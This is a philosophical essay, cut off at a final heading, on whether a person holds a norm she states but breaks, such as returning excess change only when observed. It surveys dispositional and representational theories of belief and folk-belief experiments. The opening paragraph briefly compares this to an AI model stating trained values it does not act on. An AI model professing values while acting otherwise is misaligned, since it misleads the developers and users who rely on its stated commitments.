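# How to Tell Whether Someone Holds a Norm They State but Do Not Follow

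## What it means to state a norm and what it means to hold one

A norm is a rule about what people ought or ought not to do, such as "keep your promises" or "don't hit your sister." People usually state norms without meaning to deceive anyone, yet many repeatedly break the norms they state. Whether such a person really holds the norm is partly a question for the philosophy of mind, because it depends on what a belief is, and partly one for moral philosophy and psychology. Parents face this question when a child recites the rule about sharing but keeps the toy, and AI developers face a version of it when a model states the values they trained it to have but does not act on them.

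To state a norm is just to affirm it in words. Holding one takes more: the person has to believe, on her own account, that the thing ought to be done. That is different from believing that society, or some group, requires it. A visitor to a mosque may be quite certain that the congregation requires him to take off his shoes, and take them off, without thinking for himself that shoes are wrong there. (Some philosophers would hesitate to call the state of holding a norm a belief at all. Allan Gibbard (2009), in *Concepts of Concepts as Normative*, recalls that his own earlier name for the state of mind behind normative statements was "accepting a system of norms".)

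Suppose Anna says that people ought to return money that is not theirs. For years, when a cashier has given her too much change, she has returned the excess if someone was watching and kept it if no one was.

### Five ways to describe Anna

Anna may be lying. If so, her words lack sincere assent, which is agreement with a statement, aloud or in one's own head, without any intent to deceive. Gilbert Ryle pointed out in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) that we call people who fake a skill charlatans or quacks, and people who fake a motive or a habit hypocrites. A lying Anna is a hypocrite in that sense. What she says should change with her audience, and among friends who pocket extra change and joke about it, she will probably drop the line about returning it. H. H. Price observed in a lecture on belief, *The Dispositional Analysis*, that liars are the easy case. A liar says one thing to other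 people and, presumably, another to herself. Price found it harder to know what to do with self-deceivers, who tell themselves the same thing they tell everyone else but act otherwise. So even if we were satisfied that Anna means what she says, we would still have to ask whether she holds the norm.

She may instead hold the norm but fail to follow it. She thinks she ought to give the money back, but each time she gives in to the temptation to keep it. If so, we should expect her to feel some discomfort afterwards. She may avoid that cashier for a week, or put the money in a charity box. She won't defend what she did if a friend finds out, and she may be glad if something takes the choice away, such as the cashier counting the change aloud. We should also expect that, when she is alone, she will follow the norm more often if the temptation is smaller. She might return a coin but keep a banknote.

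A third possibility is that she believes only that society requires people to return money. She isn't lying when she says "people ought to return it", but she means roughly what the visitor means about shoes. This Anna worries about being found out but does not feel guilty. Her conduct should change with the customs of whoever is watching, so she will keep the money openly among people who think that only a fool gives it back to a supermarket.

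Anna may also hold the opposite norm. Price distinguishes not believing a proposition from believing that it is false, and notes that everyday English doesn't separate the two. With norms, we also have to distinguish rejecting a norm from holding its opposite. Someone who rejects the norm of returning money may think only that keeping it is allowed, and would feel little either way about handing it back. Someone who holds the opposite norm in the strict sense thinks that one *ought* to keep the money, perhaps because shops should bear the cost of their own mistakes. She would feel that she had done something wrong, or at least feeble, when she handed money back under observation, and she would tell her brother to keep his. In both cases we would still need to explain why Anna states the norm, so we usually add that she is lying, deceiving herself, or reporting what society requires.

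Finally, Anna may be in between. She has some of the tendencies typical of a person who believes that money should go back to its owner but lacks others, and there is no further fact about what she "really" believes. Eric Schwitzgebel, in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, compares this with a character trait. A woman he calls Villia is scrupulously honest except about her dating life, so neither "yes" nor "no" quite answers whether she is honest. An in-between Anna might be sincerely indignant when a colleague pockets extra change, yet feel no unease about doing it herself. We should expect that split to persist, and further questions to fill in its details without producing a plain yes or no.

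Schwitzgebel also lists two other readings that philosophers have proposed for cases like this. The person may shift between believing the thing and believing its contrary, or she may believe both at once. Whether either reading makes sense depends on what one takes a belief to be.

### Two pictures of belief

In philosophy, "belief" has a broader meaning than it does in religion. It is roughly the attitude of taking something to be true, so believing that there is a mug on the desk counts. A person can also hold a belief while not thinking about it. Price had believed for many years that Rome was founded in 753 BC, and he remarks that if a belief existed only while its owner was thinking of it, we would lose most of our beliefs every time we fell asleep. So beliefs last, though philosophers still disagree about what sort of lasting thing a belief is.

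On one view, a belief is a stored representation. If Anna believes that people ought to return money that is not theirs, she has a representation with that content, which she can retrieve and reason with when it is relevant. Schwitzgebel's *The Nature of Belief From a Philosophical Perspective* (2022) gives the example of a man who wants a beer, retrieves the representation that there is beer in the fridge, does a little practical reasoning, and walks to the kitchen. Most contemporary philosophers of mind accept the bulk of this view, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006). To count as a belief, the stored representation must also be ready for use in the ways we regard as typical of belief, in drawing conclusions and in working out how to get what one wants.

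The other picture treats a belief as a pattern of dispositions, which are standing tendencies to act, think or feel in certain ways when certain conditions arise. In Ryle's example, to call a pane of glass brittle is to say that it would shatter if something struck it, not that anything is happening to it now. This can be true of a pane that nothing ever strikes. Unlike brittleness, which shows itself in more or less one way, most of the dispositions that interest us in people show themselves in many. Ryle gives the example of the heroine's pride in *Pride and Prejudice*. Jane Austen had to show her acting, talking, thinking and feeling in all sorts of situations, because no single reaction would have amounted to that kind of pride.

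Ryle thinks belief is like that. His best-known example is a skater who believes that the ice is dangerously thin. She tells herself and others that it is thin, objects when people deny it, and draws conclusions from it. But she also skates warily, shudders, imagines accidents and warns the other skaters. *The Concept of Mind* describes belief as a tendency to make "certain executive and imaginative moves" as well as theoretical ones, and to have certain feelings. Elsewhere in the book, Ryle reverses the example with a skater who insists, to himself and to us, that the ice will hold. Yet he keeps to the edge of the pond, calls his children away from the middle and keeps an eye on the life-belts. Ryle concludes that this skater has qualms, however often he says otherwise.

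Later versions of this picture specify the dispositions more explicitly. Schwitzgebel (2002), in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, sorts them into dispositions to outward behaviour, conscious experience (such as surprise when the fridge turns out to be empty) and changes in mental state, such as drawing a conclusion. To believe something, on his account, is to match well enough the cluster of dispositions that we associate with believing it, and no single disposition is necessary or sufficient. For Anna's norm, the cluster would include handing back the change, feeling uneasy about keeping it, and concluding that the extra ten euros in her purse are not hers to spend.

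If beliefs are stored items, Anna presumably either has this one or doesn't. If she has it and it doesn't come to mind at the till, she has failed to retrieve it but still has it. She could also store two contradictory beliefs and retrieve them on different occasions. If beliefs are patterns of dispositions, we should expect partial matches now and then. But believing both the norm and its contrary seems impossible, just as nobody can have the whole profile of both an extravert and an introvert at the same time.

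Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum, in *Against dispositionalism* (2018), defend the view that beliefs are stored, structured representations, and tie belief to general facts about how people acquire, store and change them. They object that a list of dispositions describes a pattern without explaining its causes. Schwitzgebel (2023), in *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!*, replies that the storage view oversimplifies the mind. He argues that its defenders would have to specify which stored item governs a given action, which of countless nearly redundant items a person has stored, and what happens to an item while someone gradually comes to believe something. Moore and Botterill (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, argue that Schwitzgebel's improvements to the dispositional account do not succeed.

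An older objection to the dispositional picture matters more for Anna. What people do depends not only on a given belief but also on their desires and other beliefs. Someone who believes it will rain takes an umbrella only if she minds getting wet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a Muscovite in 1937 who thinks Stalin's purges are wrong and keeps quiet about it. His public behaviour is a poor guide to his belief because other people are watching. Anna may be the opposite case, someone who behaves well because she has an audience and not because she believes she should. Or the audience may only be helping her do what she already thinks is right. Both pictures allow either explanation, and on both her conduct is evidence about her belief, though not proof.

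### A slip and a pattern

It matters a good deal that Anna consistently keeps the extra change. If she had kept it only once, she might have been in a hurry or on the phone, or she might not have counted it. Price describes a man who firmly believes that toadstools are poisonous but eats one for breakfast because he mistakes it for a mushroom. Eating it doesn't show that he thinks toadstools are safe. A slip like this comes from a passing circumstance and reveals very little about what the person believes.

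To find out whether something was a slip we look at the record. Ryle makes the point about success. A soldier hits the bull's-eye, and we want to know whether it was skill or luck. One shot can't settle it, so we look at his next shots, his past record, his explanations and the advice he gives his neighbour. The same procedure works for failures. Say that cashiers have overpaid Anna twenty times, ten times with someone watching and ten times without, and that she returned the money on all of the first ten occasions and kept it on all of the others. Could that be carelessness? If carelessness strikes at random, whoever is watching, the likeliest way to get such a record is for her to keep the money half the time, and even then the chance of this exact split is one in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. (An audience might make her more attentive, of course, which would improve the odds. But then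 she should sometimes notice the error when she is alone, and give the money back.)

So a steady pattern rules out a slip, for practical purposes, but it may not show that she doesn't believe what she says. Price gives another example, of a man who declares that no one can do a good day's work without a good night's sleep, yet repeatedly sits up until half past one playing bridge before a heavy day. We are inclined to say that he doesn't really believe it. Price thinks there is a good deal of truth in such remarks, but that the inference is often shakier than it looks. Before drawing it, he says, we have to consider what the person was trying to achieve, whether he saw that the belief applied to his situation, and how well he keeps his head in such situations.

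Any of those things can recur. The card table is there every Monday, and every time Anna is alone with too much change, she has the chance to keep free money. A constant temptation can make someone lapse every time, and so can a constant obstacle. Perhaps Anna dreads holding up a queue to correct a stranger, and overcomes the dread only when she is with a friend who would think badly of her for keeping quiet. Her regular lapses must have a lasting cause, but it could be either a missing belief or a lasting weakness or fear that works against a belief she does have.

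Excuses of this kind can't be unlimited, or we could credit anybody with any belief. Schwitzgebel suggests asking how far the deviation spreads. His example is Joe, who believes that there is beer in his fridge but denies it to a thirsty guest. If Joe is merely stingy, only the denial conflicts with the belief, and he will go to the fridge himself once the guest has left. If he understood the question and had no motive for concealment, we should expect his other behaviour to conflict with the belief too, and it is natural to conclude that he doesn't realise the beer is there. For Anna, that means looking beyond what she does at the till to what she does with lost wallets and what she thinks of other people who keep what they find.

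### Why the choice matters

We attribute beliefs to people largely to predict what they will do, and the five descriptions of Anna differ most in what they predict for situations nobody has seen her in. An employer deciding whether to leave her alone with the cash box may not care which description is true, since several of them would be reason enough not to. A friend wondering whether Anna will own up if he asks her directly has more reason to care.

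We also blame people differently, reproaching a liar for the deceit and a weak-willed person for the weakness, perhaps with some sympathy. If someone thinks that shops should pay for their own mistakes, it is sensible to dispute that view. If Anna already agrees that the money should go back, a lecture on property is mostly useless, although a reminder at the right moment might help.

Teaching can change what a person does without changing what she believes. Herbert Kelman, a social psychologist, distinguished three processes by which other people influence us. In compliance a person goes along for reward or approval, in identification for the sake of a relationship, and in internalization because the new behaviour fits her own values. He wanted to know when the resulting change is superficial and temporary, and when it lasts and becomes part of the person's beliefs and values. A camera above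 the till would probably make Anna return the shop's money under almost any of the five descriptions. But if she believes only that society requires her to return it, she will go back to keeping the change once the camera breaks.

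## Whether sincere agreement is enough for belief

Suppose that Anna isn't lying when she says that people ought to return money that is not theirs. She inwardly agrees with it, and she is giving her own view, not reporting what society requires. She still keeps the extra change when nobody is watching. Some philosophers would say that her sincere agreement is enough for her to believe that people ought to return the money, whatever she does at the till. Others think that belief requires more than sincere agreement.

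### Four people who mean what they say

Philosophers have debated this largely through invented examples, and some of the best known are Schwitzgebel's. Juliet is a white philosophy professor who has studied the research on race and intelligence, and who argues sincerely and often that all races are equally intelligent. But when she sees a new class, the black students never look bright to her. An insightful remark surprises her more if a black student makes it, and her bias affects her grading. She may know all this about herself and be trying to change.

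Kaipeng agrees with the Stoics that death is not bad. He can recite their arguments and finds them compelling every time. Yet he trembles on the battlefield, and not only because he expects pain. He also goes to some trouble to put off his own death.

Ben reads an email saying that the bridge on his way to work will be closed for a month. He realises at once that he will have to take another route. Yet on each of the next two mornings he drives towards the bridge. He also talks his spouse into collecting the dry cleaning, although his new route passes the shop.

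Schwitzgebel (2017), in *The Pragmatic Metaphysics of Belief*, imagines Daniel, a graduate student who insists that low-paid workers deserve at least as much respect as well-paid people. Daniel tips generously as a matter of policy and argues the point with his right-leaning uncle. But he defers without thinking to doctors, lawyers and engineers, and when he tries to show respect to a man clearing tables, he comes across as condescending. If a well-dressed man interrupts a shop assistant who is talking to a poorly dressed customer, Daniel usually sees nothing odd in it, though he would find it rude if the roles were reversed.

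Ben's trouble is memory and Kaipeng's looks like fear, whereas many of Juliet's and Daniel's feelings, choices and judgements don't match what they say. We shouldn't assume that one answer will fit all four. Daniel is the closest to Anna, because he affirms a norm.

### The case for taking people at their word

Intellectualism is the view that sincere agreement is enough, or nearly enough, for belief. Schwitzgebel quotes a principle of Saul Kripke's that leads directly to this view, which is that a normal speaker of English who reflects on a sentence and sincerely assents to it believes what it says. L. Jonathan Cohen defined belief as a disposition to feel that something is true when one considers it, whether or not one is willing to act on it.

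Intellectualists still have to explain why Kaipeng trembles. In *Alief and Belief*, Tamar Gendler (2008) proposed a separate state of mind for such cases, which she called "alief". Her first example is the Grand Canyon Skywalk, a glass walkway that extends 70 feet from the rim, thousands of feet above the canyon floor. Visitors who step onto it believe that it will hold, or they wouldn't go, but some are still terrified. An alief combines a representation of something (a long drop), a feeling (fear) and a readiness to move in a certain way (backwards), and the right sight or thought triggers all three together. It is automatic and doesn't respond to reasons.

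Gendler draws on experiments by the psychologist Paul Rozin. In one, people watched someone pour sugar into two bottles, then chose which bottle to label "sugar" and which "sodium cyanide". They were reluctant to eat sugar from the bottle with the cyanide label. In a later version the label read "not sodium cyanide, not poison", and people were still reluctant, though less so. It is hard to see what false belief could explain this reluctance.

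On this account, Juliet believes that the races are equal and also has racist aliefs. Anna would believe that people ought to return the money and perhaps have an alief like "Free money! Pocket it!" I doubt that this explains much of Anna's behavior, though, because alief better explains an automatic reaction, such as a flinch, than a settled way of acting. Anna has the whole walk home to notice the money in her purse, and she could go back.

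According to Schwitzgebel, Aaron Zimmerman reaches the same verdict by looking at how we criticise people. If someone believed that the bridge was open, we would call him ignorant or try to argue him into accepting that it is closed. Nobody would do either to Ben, so Ben doesn't believe that it is open. Schwitzgebel replies that our reactions are divided. We can remind Ben of the evidence he is neglecting, and he can reproach himself for stupidly thinking the bridge was open. We can praise Juliet for her grasp of the research, but not for deep egalitarian convictions.

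Gendler's main argument is that belief changes with the evidence, whereas alief changes with habit. If the man on the Skywalk learned that the glass was cracked, he would stop believing that he was safe, but he trembles however good the safety record is. Sensitivity to evidence is a reasonable way to separate belief from alief in that case, but Marley-Payne, in *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief*, shows that it doesn't work as a general test. What people say can be quite insensitive to evidence. His character Rich says that there is nothing wrong with eating meat, and no testimony about cruelty would make him say otherwise, though a visit to a slaughterhouse would. A teenager changes his mind about the job market when his friends tell him it has changed but not when his family does. Nonverbal behavior can also be very sensitive to evidence. A baseball fielder watches the ball and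 runs to the right spot, although he couldn't tell you where it will land.

Reflection doesn't always improve judgment. Marley-Payne cites a 1999 experiment in which basketball experts who had to give and analyse their reasons before predicting the result of a game did worse, on the whole, than those who simply predicted it. Findings like this show that we can't reserve the word "belief" for reflective agreement on the ground that only it responds to evidence, though reflective agreement and gut reactions may not respond equally well overall.

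Intellectualists can also appeal to self-knowledge. We don't usually have to observe ourselves to find out what we believe. If you ask me whether I believe it will rain, I look at the sky. Alex Byrne has argued that this procedure is self-verifying, meaning that anyone who reaches a conclusion this way and then says "I believe that" is right about her own belief. If so, Daniel only has to ask himself whether low-paid workers deserve equal respect, conclude that they do, and report that belief. Schwitzgebel accepts that intellectualism and easy self-knowledge go together, but he denies that self-knowledge is this easy. On his view, Daniel can't know what he believes until he knows how he treats people.

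I don't think the appeal to self-knowledge decides much. Everyone agrees that Daniel knows, without having to investigate, what he sincerely thinks when he considers the question. The dispute is about whether to call that his belief, and the argument works only if we already assume that we should.

The link between belief and reasoning looks more promising, since we are supposed to draw conclusions from our beliefs. Daniel draws conclusions from his norm when he votes and when he argues with his uncle. But he also makes judgements that go against it, for instance about who is being rude to whom, just as Juliet judges particular students to be less bright than they are. So his norm conflicts with some of his thinking as well as with his habits.

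### The opposite belief, a shifting one, or both

David Hunter, in a manuscript that Schwitzgebel discusses, says that to believe something is to be disposed to act and react in ways that would achieve one's goals if it were true. On this view, Juliet believes that black people are less intelligent, but is alienated from that belief as a smoker may be alienated from his craving. If Schwitzgebel had to choose, he would sooner attribute the racist belief to her than the egalitarian one, because her students and colleagues have to live with her everyday behaviour rather than her arguments. But he thinks that the choice leaves out too much, because Juliet's ways of acting and reacting also include arguing for equality, being shocked by open racism and trying to correct herself.

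Hunter's answer has an extra difficulty when the statement is a norm. If someone denies that two groups are equal, she has to think that one of them is ahead. But Anna can lack the norm about returning money without holding the opposite one, since wanting the money is enough to explain why she keeps it.

Darrell Rowbottom thinks that at least some of these people change their minds and change them back. Schwitzgebel had raised two objections to this view. It leaves unclear what Juliet believes when she isn't thinking about race, such as while mowing the lawn. She could also have a racist reaction at the very moment she sincerely judges that the races are equal, such as while marking a black student's essay on equality. Rowbottom replies in *How Might Degrees of Belief Shift?* that her confidence that the races are equal needn't change all the time. It may stay the same while she mows the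 lawn and drop only when something triggers the change. When she marks the essay, her confidence may be fluctuating too fast for her to notice, or she may be wrong about how confident she is.

He describes two ways in which such shifts could happen. Write D(*p* | *b*) for a person's degree of belief in *p* given background information *b*, and let *p* be "death is bad". Suppose that for Kaipeng

D(*p* | death is imminent) = 0.9

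D(*p* | death is not imminent) = 0.1

In the barracks the lower figure applies, and he sincerely says that death is not bad. On the battlefield he learns that death is close, so the higher figure applies, and he trembles. Only his information has changed, while the two figures stay the same. In the other kind of shift, he has no new information, but fear or some other mood changes the figures by making him more confident that death is bad.

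Rowbottom claims only that shifting is a serious possibility and that it explains some cases, which seems right. It also suggests a question to put to Anna. If she stops believing in the norm whenever she is alone with too much change, then at that moment, with the coins in her hand, she should be inclined to say that keeping them is all right. If she would still say that she ought to give them back, shifting is a poor explanation. (One could insist that she is mistaken about her own confidence at that moment. But if we use that reply every time, it becomes hard to see what could count against the view.)

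Schwitzgebel reads Brie Gertler as saying that people like Juliet believe both things at once. He objects that this is baffling until we specify the respects in which Juliet does and doesn't think and act like someone who believes in equality. Once we have done that, he doesn't see what the claim about two beliefs contributes. He compares Juliet to his computer, which is almost always stable but tends to crash after a print job. We could call it both stable and unstable, but it would be more helpful to say when it crashes.

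### The argument for in-between belief

Schwitzgebel himself thinks Juliet, Kaipeng and Ben are in between believing and not believing. He bases this partly on our reactions to the cases and partly on a general argument that in-between cases must be possible.

1. To believe something is to have many dispositions, of which saying it is only one.
2. People sometimes have only some of these. There may be an excuse for the gap. A skater who believes that the ice is thin may fail to warn the others because the sun is in his eyes.
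3. Such excuses must have limits.
4. So a person can have some of the dispositions and lack others without an excuse.
5. Between having all of them and having none there are countless mixtures, with no sharp line anywhere that separates believers from everyone else.
6. "Believes" is therefore a vague word, like "tall", and for people somewhere in the middle it is not quite right to say either that they believe or that they don't.

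The mixtures differ in kind as well as in amount, so we can't describe them with a single number for confidence. Juliet is quite sure that the races are equal when she argues about it, but not when she marks essays. Calling her 70 per cent sure would leave out that difference.

A convinced intellectualist will reject the first step, because if belief is only a disposition to agree, trembling and biased grading are not part of it and there is no gap to excuse. So much depends on whether the first step is right. Schwitzgebel points out that one needn't share his theory to accept it. Even if beliefs are stored representations, a person can use one in some of the ways typical of belief and not in others.

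We also can't tell from the argument which people are in-between cases. Gendler denies that her own cases are in-between, and Schwitzgebel agrees with her about the Skywalk. He would say that the frightened visitor simply believes the floor is solid. The visitor departs from that belief in one narrow way, arguably with an excuse, whereas Juliet departs from her stated view in many ways, including in the conclusions she draws about people. By that standard, we can't classify Anna from what she does at the till alone. She is closer to the Skywalk visitor if she lapses only there and feels bad about it, but closer to Juliet if the till is one of many places where she acts as though the money were hers.

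In some conversations we can still give a yes-or-no answer. If we want to know which side Juliet will take in a debate, we can say that she believes in equality. If a black student asks a friend whether to take Juliet's class, the friend can fairly say that Juliet doesn't believe in equality. The account also affects how we use "knows". Schwitzgebel holds that Ben knows all along that the bridge is closed, although he only half believes it, because knowing is a capacity and believing is a tendency. Most epistemologists would reject this, since they think knowing something entails believing it. But it fits the way we talk about people like Anna, who "knows perfectly well" that she should hand the money back.

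### The reply from stored representations

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's *Against dispositionalism* explains these cases by proposing that people keep their beliefs in separate stores, which can contradict each other. The philosopher David Lewis once believed that Nassau Street ran north to south, that a nearby railway ran east to west, and that the two were parallel. He could believe all three because he never brought them together. On this account, Juliet has an egalitarian belief in one store and a racist belief in another. Only the egalitarian belief is available when she plans or speaks, and the racist one guides her less considered behaviour. Ben has stored the news about the bridge but fails to retrieve it in the morning.

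Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum add that Schwitzgebel's cases seem to lack a clear answer because he hasn't told us enough about them. More tests could show what a person has stored and what she can retrieve. We might check whether she can recognise something she can't recall, or whether she answers one question faster than another. How a person represents something can also affect how well she performs a task. In an old card-sorting experiment they cite, people told to pick out the spades and clubs were much faster and made fewer mistakes than people told to pick out the cards that were neither diamonds nor hearts, even though these are the same cards. The extra work of handling "neither" is a natural explanation for the difference, which is hard to explain if a belief about the task is only a disposition to sort cards into those piles.

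Moore and Botterill make a similar case but classify the examples differently. They suggest that Ben may consciously believe the bridge is closed while also having an older state, perhaps just a habit, that takes over when he is half asleep. They treat Juliet's case in much the same way. In their version, she says that all races are equally beautiful but responds more warmly to conventionally beautiful white faces.

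Moore and Botterill also attack the idea that each belief comes with a typical set of dispositions. They repeat the older objection that conduct also depends on desires and other beliefs. Socrates, for example, believed that there was hemlock in the cup and still drank it. Many beliefs also seem to have no typical behaviour. Someone who believes that Napoleon died on St Helena seems to do nothing typical of that belief, apart from saying so when asked. Moore and Botterill conclude that dispositions are evidence of beliefs, and partly their effects, but not what beliefs consist of.

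This seems to me a strong objection to dispositionalism about belief in general, but it has less force for norms. The norm about money specifies what Anna should do with the ten euros, whereas the belief about Napoleon doesn't specify any action. Certain feelings and judgements also go with the norm fairly reliably, such as disapproval of people who keep what isn't theirs. So a norm may have a typical profile even if beliefs in general do not.

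The two sides are closer on the practical question than they sound. Moore and Botterill accept that it is sometimes vague what a person "really" believes, even when we know which representations she has. Schwitzgebel would agree about the vagueness. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum are further from him, because they think that Juliet really does hold two contradictory beliefs, and that we learn something about how her mind works by saying so. If they are right, those of her reactions that draw on the same store of beliefs should appear together, and a change to that store should affect all of them. If her dispositions have simply splintered, we have no particular reason to expect this.

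### Choosing a demanding concept of belief

In his 2017 paper, Schwitzgebel sets the theoretical argument aside and asks which concept of belief we would be better off with. He thinks we could count Daniel as a believer, a non-believer, or something in between without getting any facts wrong. In such cases we can choose the classification that serves us best, as we may have to when we decide what counts as a person or as torture. He prefers a view he calls "pragmatic," on which fully believing something also requires living accordingly.

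His main reason is that "belief" is one of the most important words in philosophy, so we should use it for the most important thing it could reasonably mean. How people generally act, react and think matters more than what they would endorse on reflection. So "belief" should refer to the general pattern, and we can use "judgement" for the reflective endorsement. On this usage, Daniel judges that low-paid workers deserve equal respect, but he doesn't fully believe it.

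He gives three further reasons not to call Daniel a believer, and thinks his case could hold without one or even two of them. Calling Daniel a believer would suggest that we value agreement most, even though talking is easier than changing one's life. It would also narrow philosophy to the intellectual side of life. Finally, it would make it too easy for people to feel good about themselves, since Daniel could establish that he has an admirable belief just by consulting his opinions, without having to look at how he treats the people who clear his table.

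Some people worry that telling Daniel he doesn't really believe what he says will only make him defensive. Schwitzgebel replies that the research on confronting people about prejudice doesn't clearly favour a soft or a hard approach, and that "it's mixed" is easier to hear than a flat denial. Daniel might also feel less pressure to change if he could say he never fully believed in equal respect, but Schwitzgebel doubts that many people would reason like that. Others suggest recognising two types of belief, one that requires only agreement and one that requires more. Schwitzgebel thinks cases like Daniel's don't divide so cleanly, and that the word "belief" on its own would become ambiguous.

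He admits one drawback. We attribute beliefs both to report what someone would say and to predict and explain what she does. The same attribution usually serves both purposes, but in Daniel's case it can't. If somebody asks him whether he believes in equal respect, "yes" is the natural answer and "it's complicated" would mislead. But it is also proper usage for his grandmother to ask whether he *really* believes it, given how he behaves, or for two cleaners gossiping about him to say that he doesn't think people like them deserve much respect.

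I find this persuasive as advice, but we learn nothing new about Daniel from it, since he will treat waiters the same way whatever we call his state of mind. The claim that a demanding concept would make people examine themselves more honestly is also a guess about psychology, and Schwitzgebel calls it a conjecture. But the advice suits anyone who wants to know whether a person holds a norm in order to predict what she will do, because sincere agreement alone mainly predicts what she will say.

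### What ordinary people say

Several philosophers in this debate appeal to the everyday notion of belief, so it matters how people use it. *When Words Speak Louder Than Actions* (Rose, Buckwalter and Turri, 2014) reports five experiments, most of them about Capgras syndrome, a rare disorder in which a patient, sometimes after a brain injury, insists that an impostor has replaced someone close to him. He typically goes on living with the "impostor" and doesn't call the police. Many philosophers had concluded that such delusions are not beliefs, or not ordinary ones.

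In the first experiment, 121 Americans read about Don, who has recovered from a car accident except that he tells everyone an impostor has replaced his wife, Katherine. In one version he still eats with her, goes to the cinema with her and sleeps in the same bed. In the other he refuses to do any of these things. Between 90 and 100 per cent of participants said that Don believes (or, in some versions of the question, thinks) that Katherine is an impostor, and how he treated her made no significant difference.

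The second experiment, with 202 people, varied how often Don said that Katherine was an impostor. In every version, he went on living with her as before. When he said it only once, participants tended to deny that he believed it, with an average answer of −0.76 on a scale from −3 (strongly disagree) to +3 (strongly agree). When he said it every day, they agreed that he believed it, with an average of 1.54.

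In the third experiment, the same participants agreed on average both that the Don who says it daily thinks Katherine is an impostor (1.63) and that he thinks she is his wife (0.70). So people seem willing to give something like Gertler's answer, at least with the word "thinks". With "believes", they accepted only the impostor statement. In the fourth experiment, 63 per cent said that Don "actually believes" it rather than "just imagines" it, and 90 per cent preferred "at least on some level thinks" to "is just imagining".

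In the last experiment, Don tells his boss, either once or every day, that the boss is a foreign spy. Some participants read that Don has a delusional disorder, and others that he has a passion for mystery novels. Repetition made both groups more willing to say that he believes his claim. The average rating rose from 3.53 to 5.43 for the deluded Don, and from 3.37 to 4.27 for the novel reader. These figures only make sense if the scale now ran from 1 to 7, with 4 as neutral. On that scale, participants leaned only slightly toward saying that the novel reader believed what he said every day. The story also leaves out how Don otherwise treats his boss, so the experiment doesn't test what people say when words and conduct conflict.

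In *Behavioral Circumscription and the Folk Psychology of Belief*, Rose, Machery and colleagues then gave the story of Don and Katherine to 5,788 people, in 26 samples from 22 countries and 17 languages. Among those who understood it, 91 per cent said Don believes Katherine is an impostor when he avoids her, and 80 per cent said so when he goes on living with her as usual. In most places a clear majority said he held the belief even when his conduct conflicted with his words. The exceptions were Iran, where people were evenly divided, and one sample from Guangzhou, China, where the majority was too small to rule out chance.

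To explain this, Rose and colleagues propose that people consider the two kinds of evidence in a strict order, much as we alphabetize words by their second letters only when their first letters match. On their account, if someone has sincerely asserted something, we credit her with believing it, however she otherwise behaves. We consider the rest of her conduct only if she hasn't asserted anything or we doubt that she was sincere. They think this may be a universal principle.

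The data fit a looser rule better. If people simply disregarded conduct, the two versions of the story should have produced the same answers. But the share who denied that Don has the belief went from 9 per cent to 20 per cent, and conduct made a significant difference in 16 of the 26 samples, though usually a small one. The researchers allow that a minority may not follow the rule. The earlier result about frequency also counts against the rule. When Don called Katherine an impostor only once, people went by his conduct, which fits the rule only if they doubted his sincerity. We can't check, because the experimenters didn't ask them. For the cross-cultural study, they informally asked 25 English speakers and some of their research partners abroad, who said that people would probably take Don to be sincere. The participants in that study also had to choose between "believes" and "does not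 believe", so nobody could answer that Don was in between.

### From delusions to norms

Most people seem to give great weight to repeated, sincere assertion when judging what someone believes, even when much of that person's conduct contradicts it. But I would be cautious about applying this to Anna. Rose and colleagues leave it to future research whether the result extends to religious belief or implicit racism, and norms differ from Don's delusion in several ways that might matter.

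Don has nothing to gain by saying that his wife is an impostor. It upsets her and makes him look ill, so if he keeps saying it, we naturally assume that he believes it. Anna's norm makes her look good, so she could repeat it for years without giving us much evidence that she holds it. Don's brain injury also gives us a ready explanation for the gap between what he says and what he does, and Anna has no such injury. Finally, Don can't be reporting what society says about Katherine, but Anna may be reporting a social norm. When someone says "people ought to return it", we often can't tell whether she is speaking for herself or for society.

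Those differences should make people slower to credit Anna with her norm. Another difference works the other way. Everybody is familiar with temptation, and we are used to hearing that someone thinks she ought to do a thing and doesn't do it. It takes some imagination to understand how a man could believe that an impostor has replaced his wife and still go to the cinema with her. So people might excuse Anna more readily than Don. The way to find out would be to run the experiment again with someone like her, varying how often she states the norm, how often she breaks it, and what she gains by stating it. (Researchers have run other experiments on whether people treat religious and moral convictions as the same kind of state as ordinary factual beliefs.)

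Even a clear result about norms wouldn't settle what belief is. Rose and colleagues say that they are studying the ordinary concept, and that philosophers may still argue for changing it. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum expect everyday attributions of belief to be wrong in many cases, because people can't see what is stored in other people's minds, so they would rather rely on psychology. Schwitzgebel thinks the ordinary word serves two purposes, and that we have to decide which matters more when they conflict. The experiments do count against the claim that everyday talk of belief breaks down when what people say conflicts with what they do, since most people keep using the word in these cases and mostly judge belief by what the person says.

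We should be careful about saying that someone believes a norm she doesn't follow, because listeners may expect her to follow it. If a friend tells the shop manager that Anna believes people should return money that isn't theirs, most listeners would probably accept that as true, and the manager may take it as a reason to leave her alone with the till. A friend who knows about the twenty occasions when Anna didn't follow this norm should mention them too.

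## Believing only that society requires it

When Anna says that people ought to return money that isn't theirs, she may be reporting only what other people think. On this reading, "one ought to do X" means "people here hold that one ought to do X". Someone who believes only the second sentence has a belief about the norm, and a good enough survey of society would settle whether it is true. A historian can be certain that medieval Christians thought it wrong to lend money at interest and still see nothing wrong with earning interest herself. Either sentence can be true while the other is false, since a whole town can hold a mistaken norm or fail to hold a sound one. It also matters who "people here" are, because Anna's family may expect her to return the money while her friends would laugh at her for doing it.

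A belief about the norm gives Anna no reason of her own to act. It is a belief about her neighbours, like the belief that they go to bed early, and it matters to her decisions only if she wants something from them, such as their good opinion. A logical rule from R. M. Hare, the Oxford philosopher who gave this reading its usual name, explains why. As *Logic Fact and representation* sets it out, no command follows from a set of premises unless at least one is itself a command. Hare made an exception for hypothetical imperatives, which tell people what to do if they want a certain result. "If you want to be welcome here, take off your shoes" can follow from facts about the congregation alone. If Anna has only the belief about the norm, "return the money" is always advice of that kind, and it stops applying to her when she no longer wants the result.

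### Hare's inverted commas

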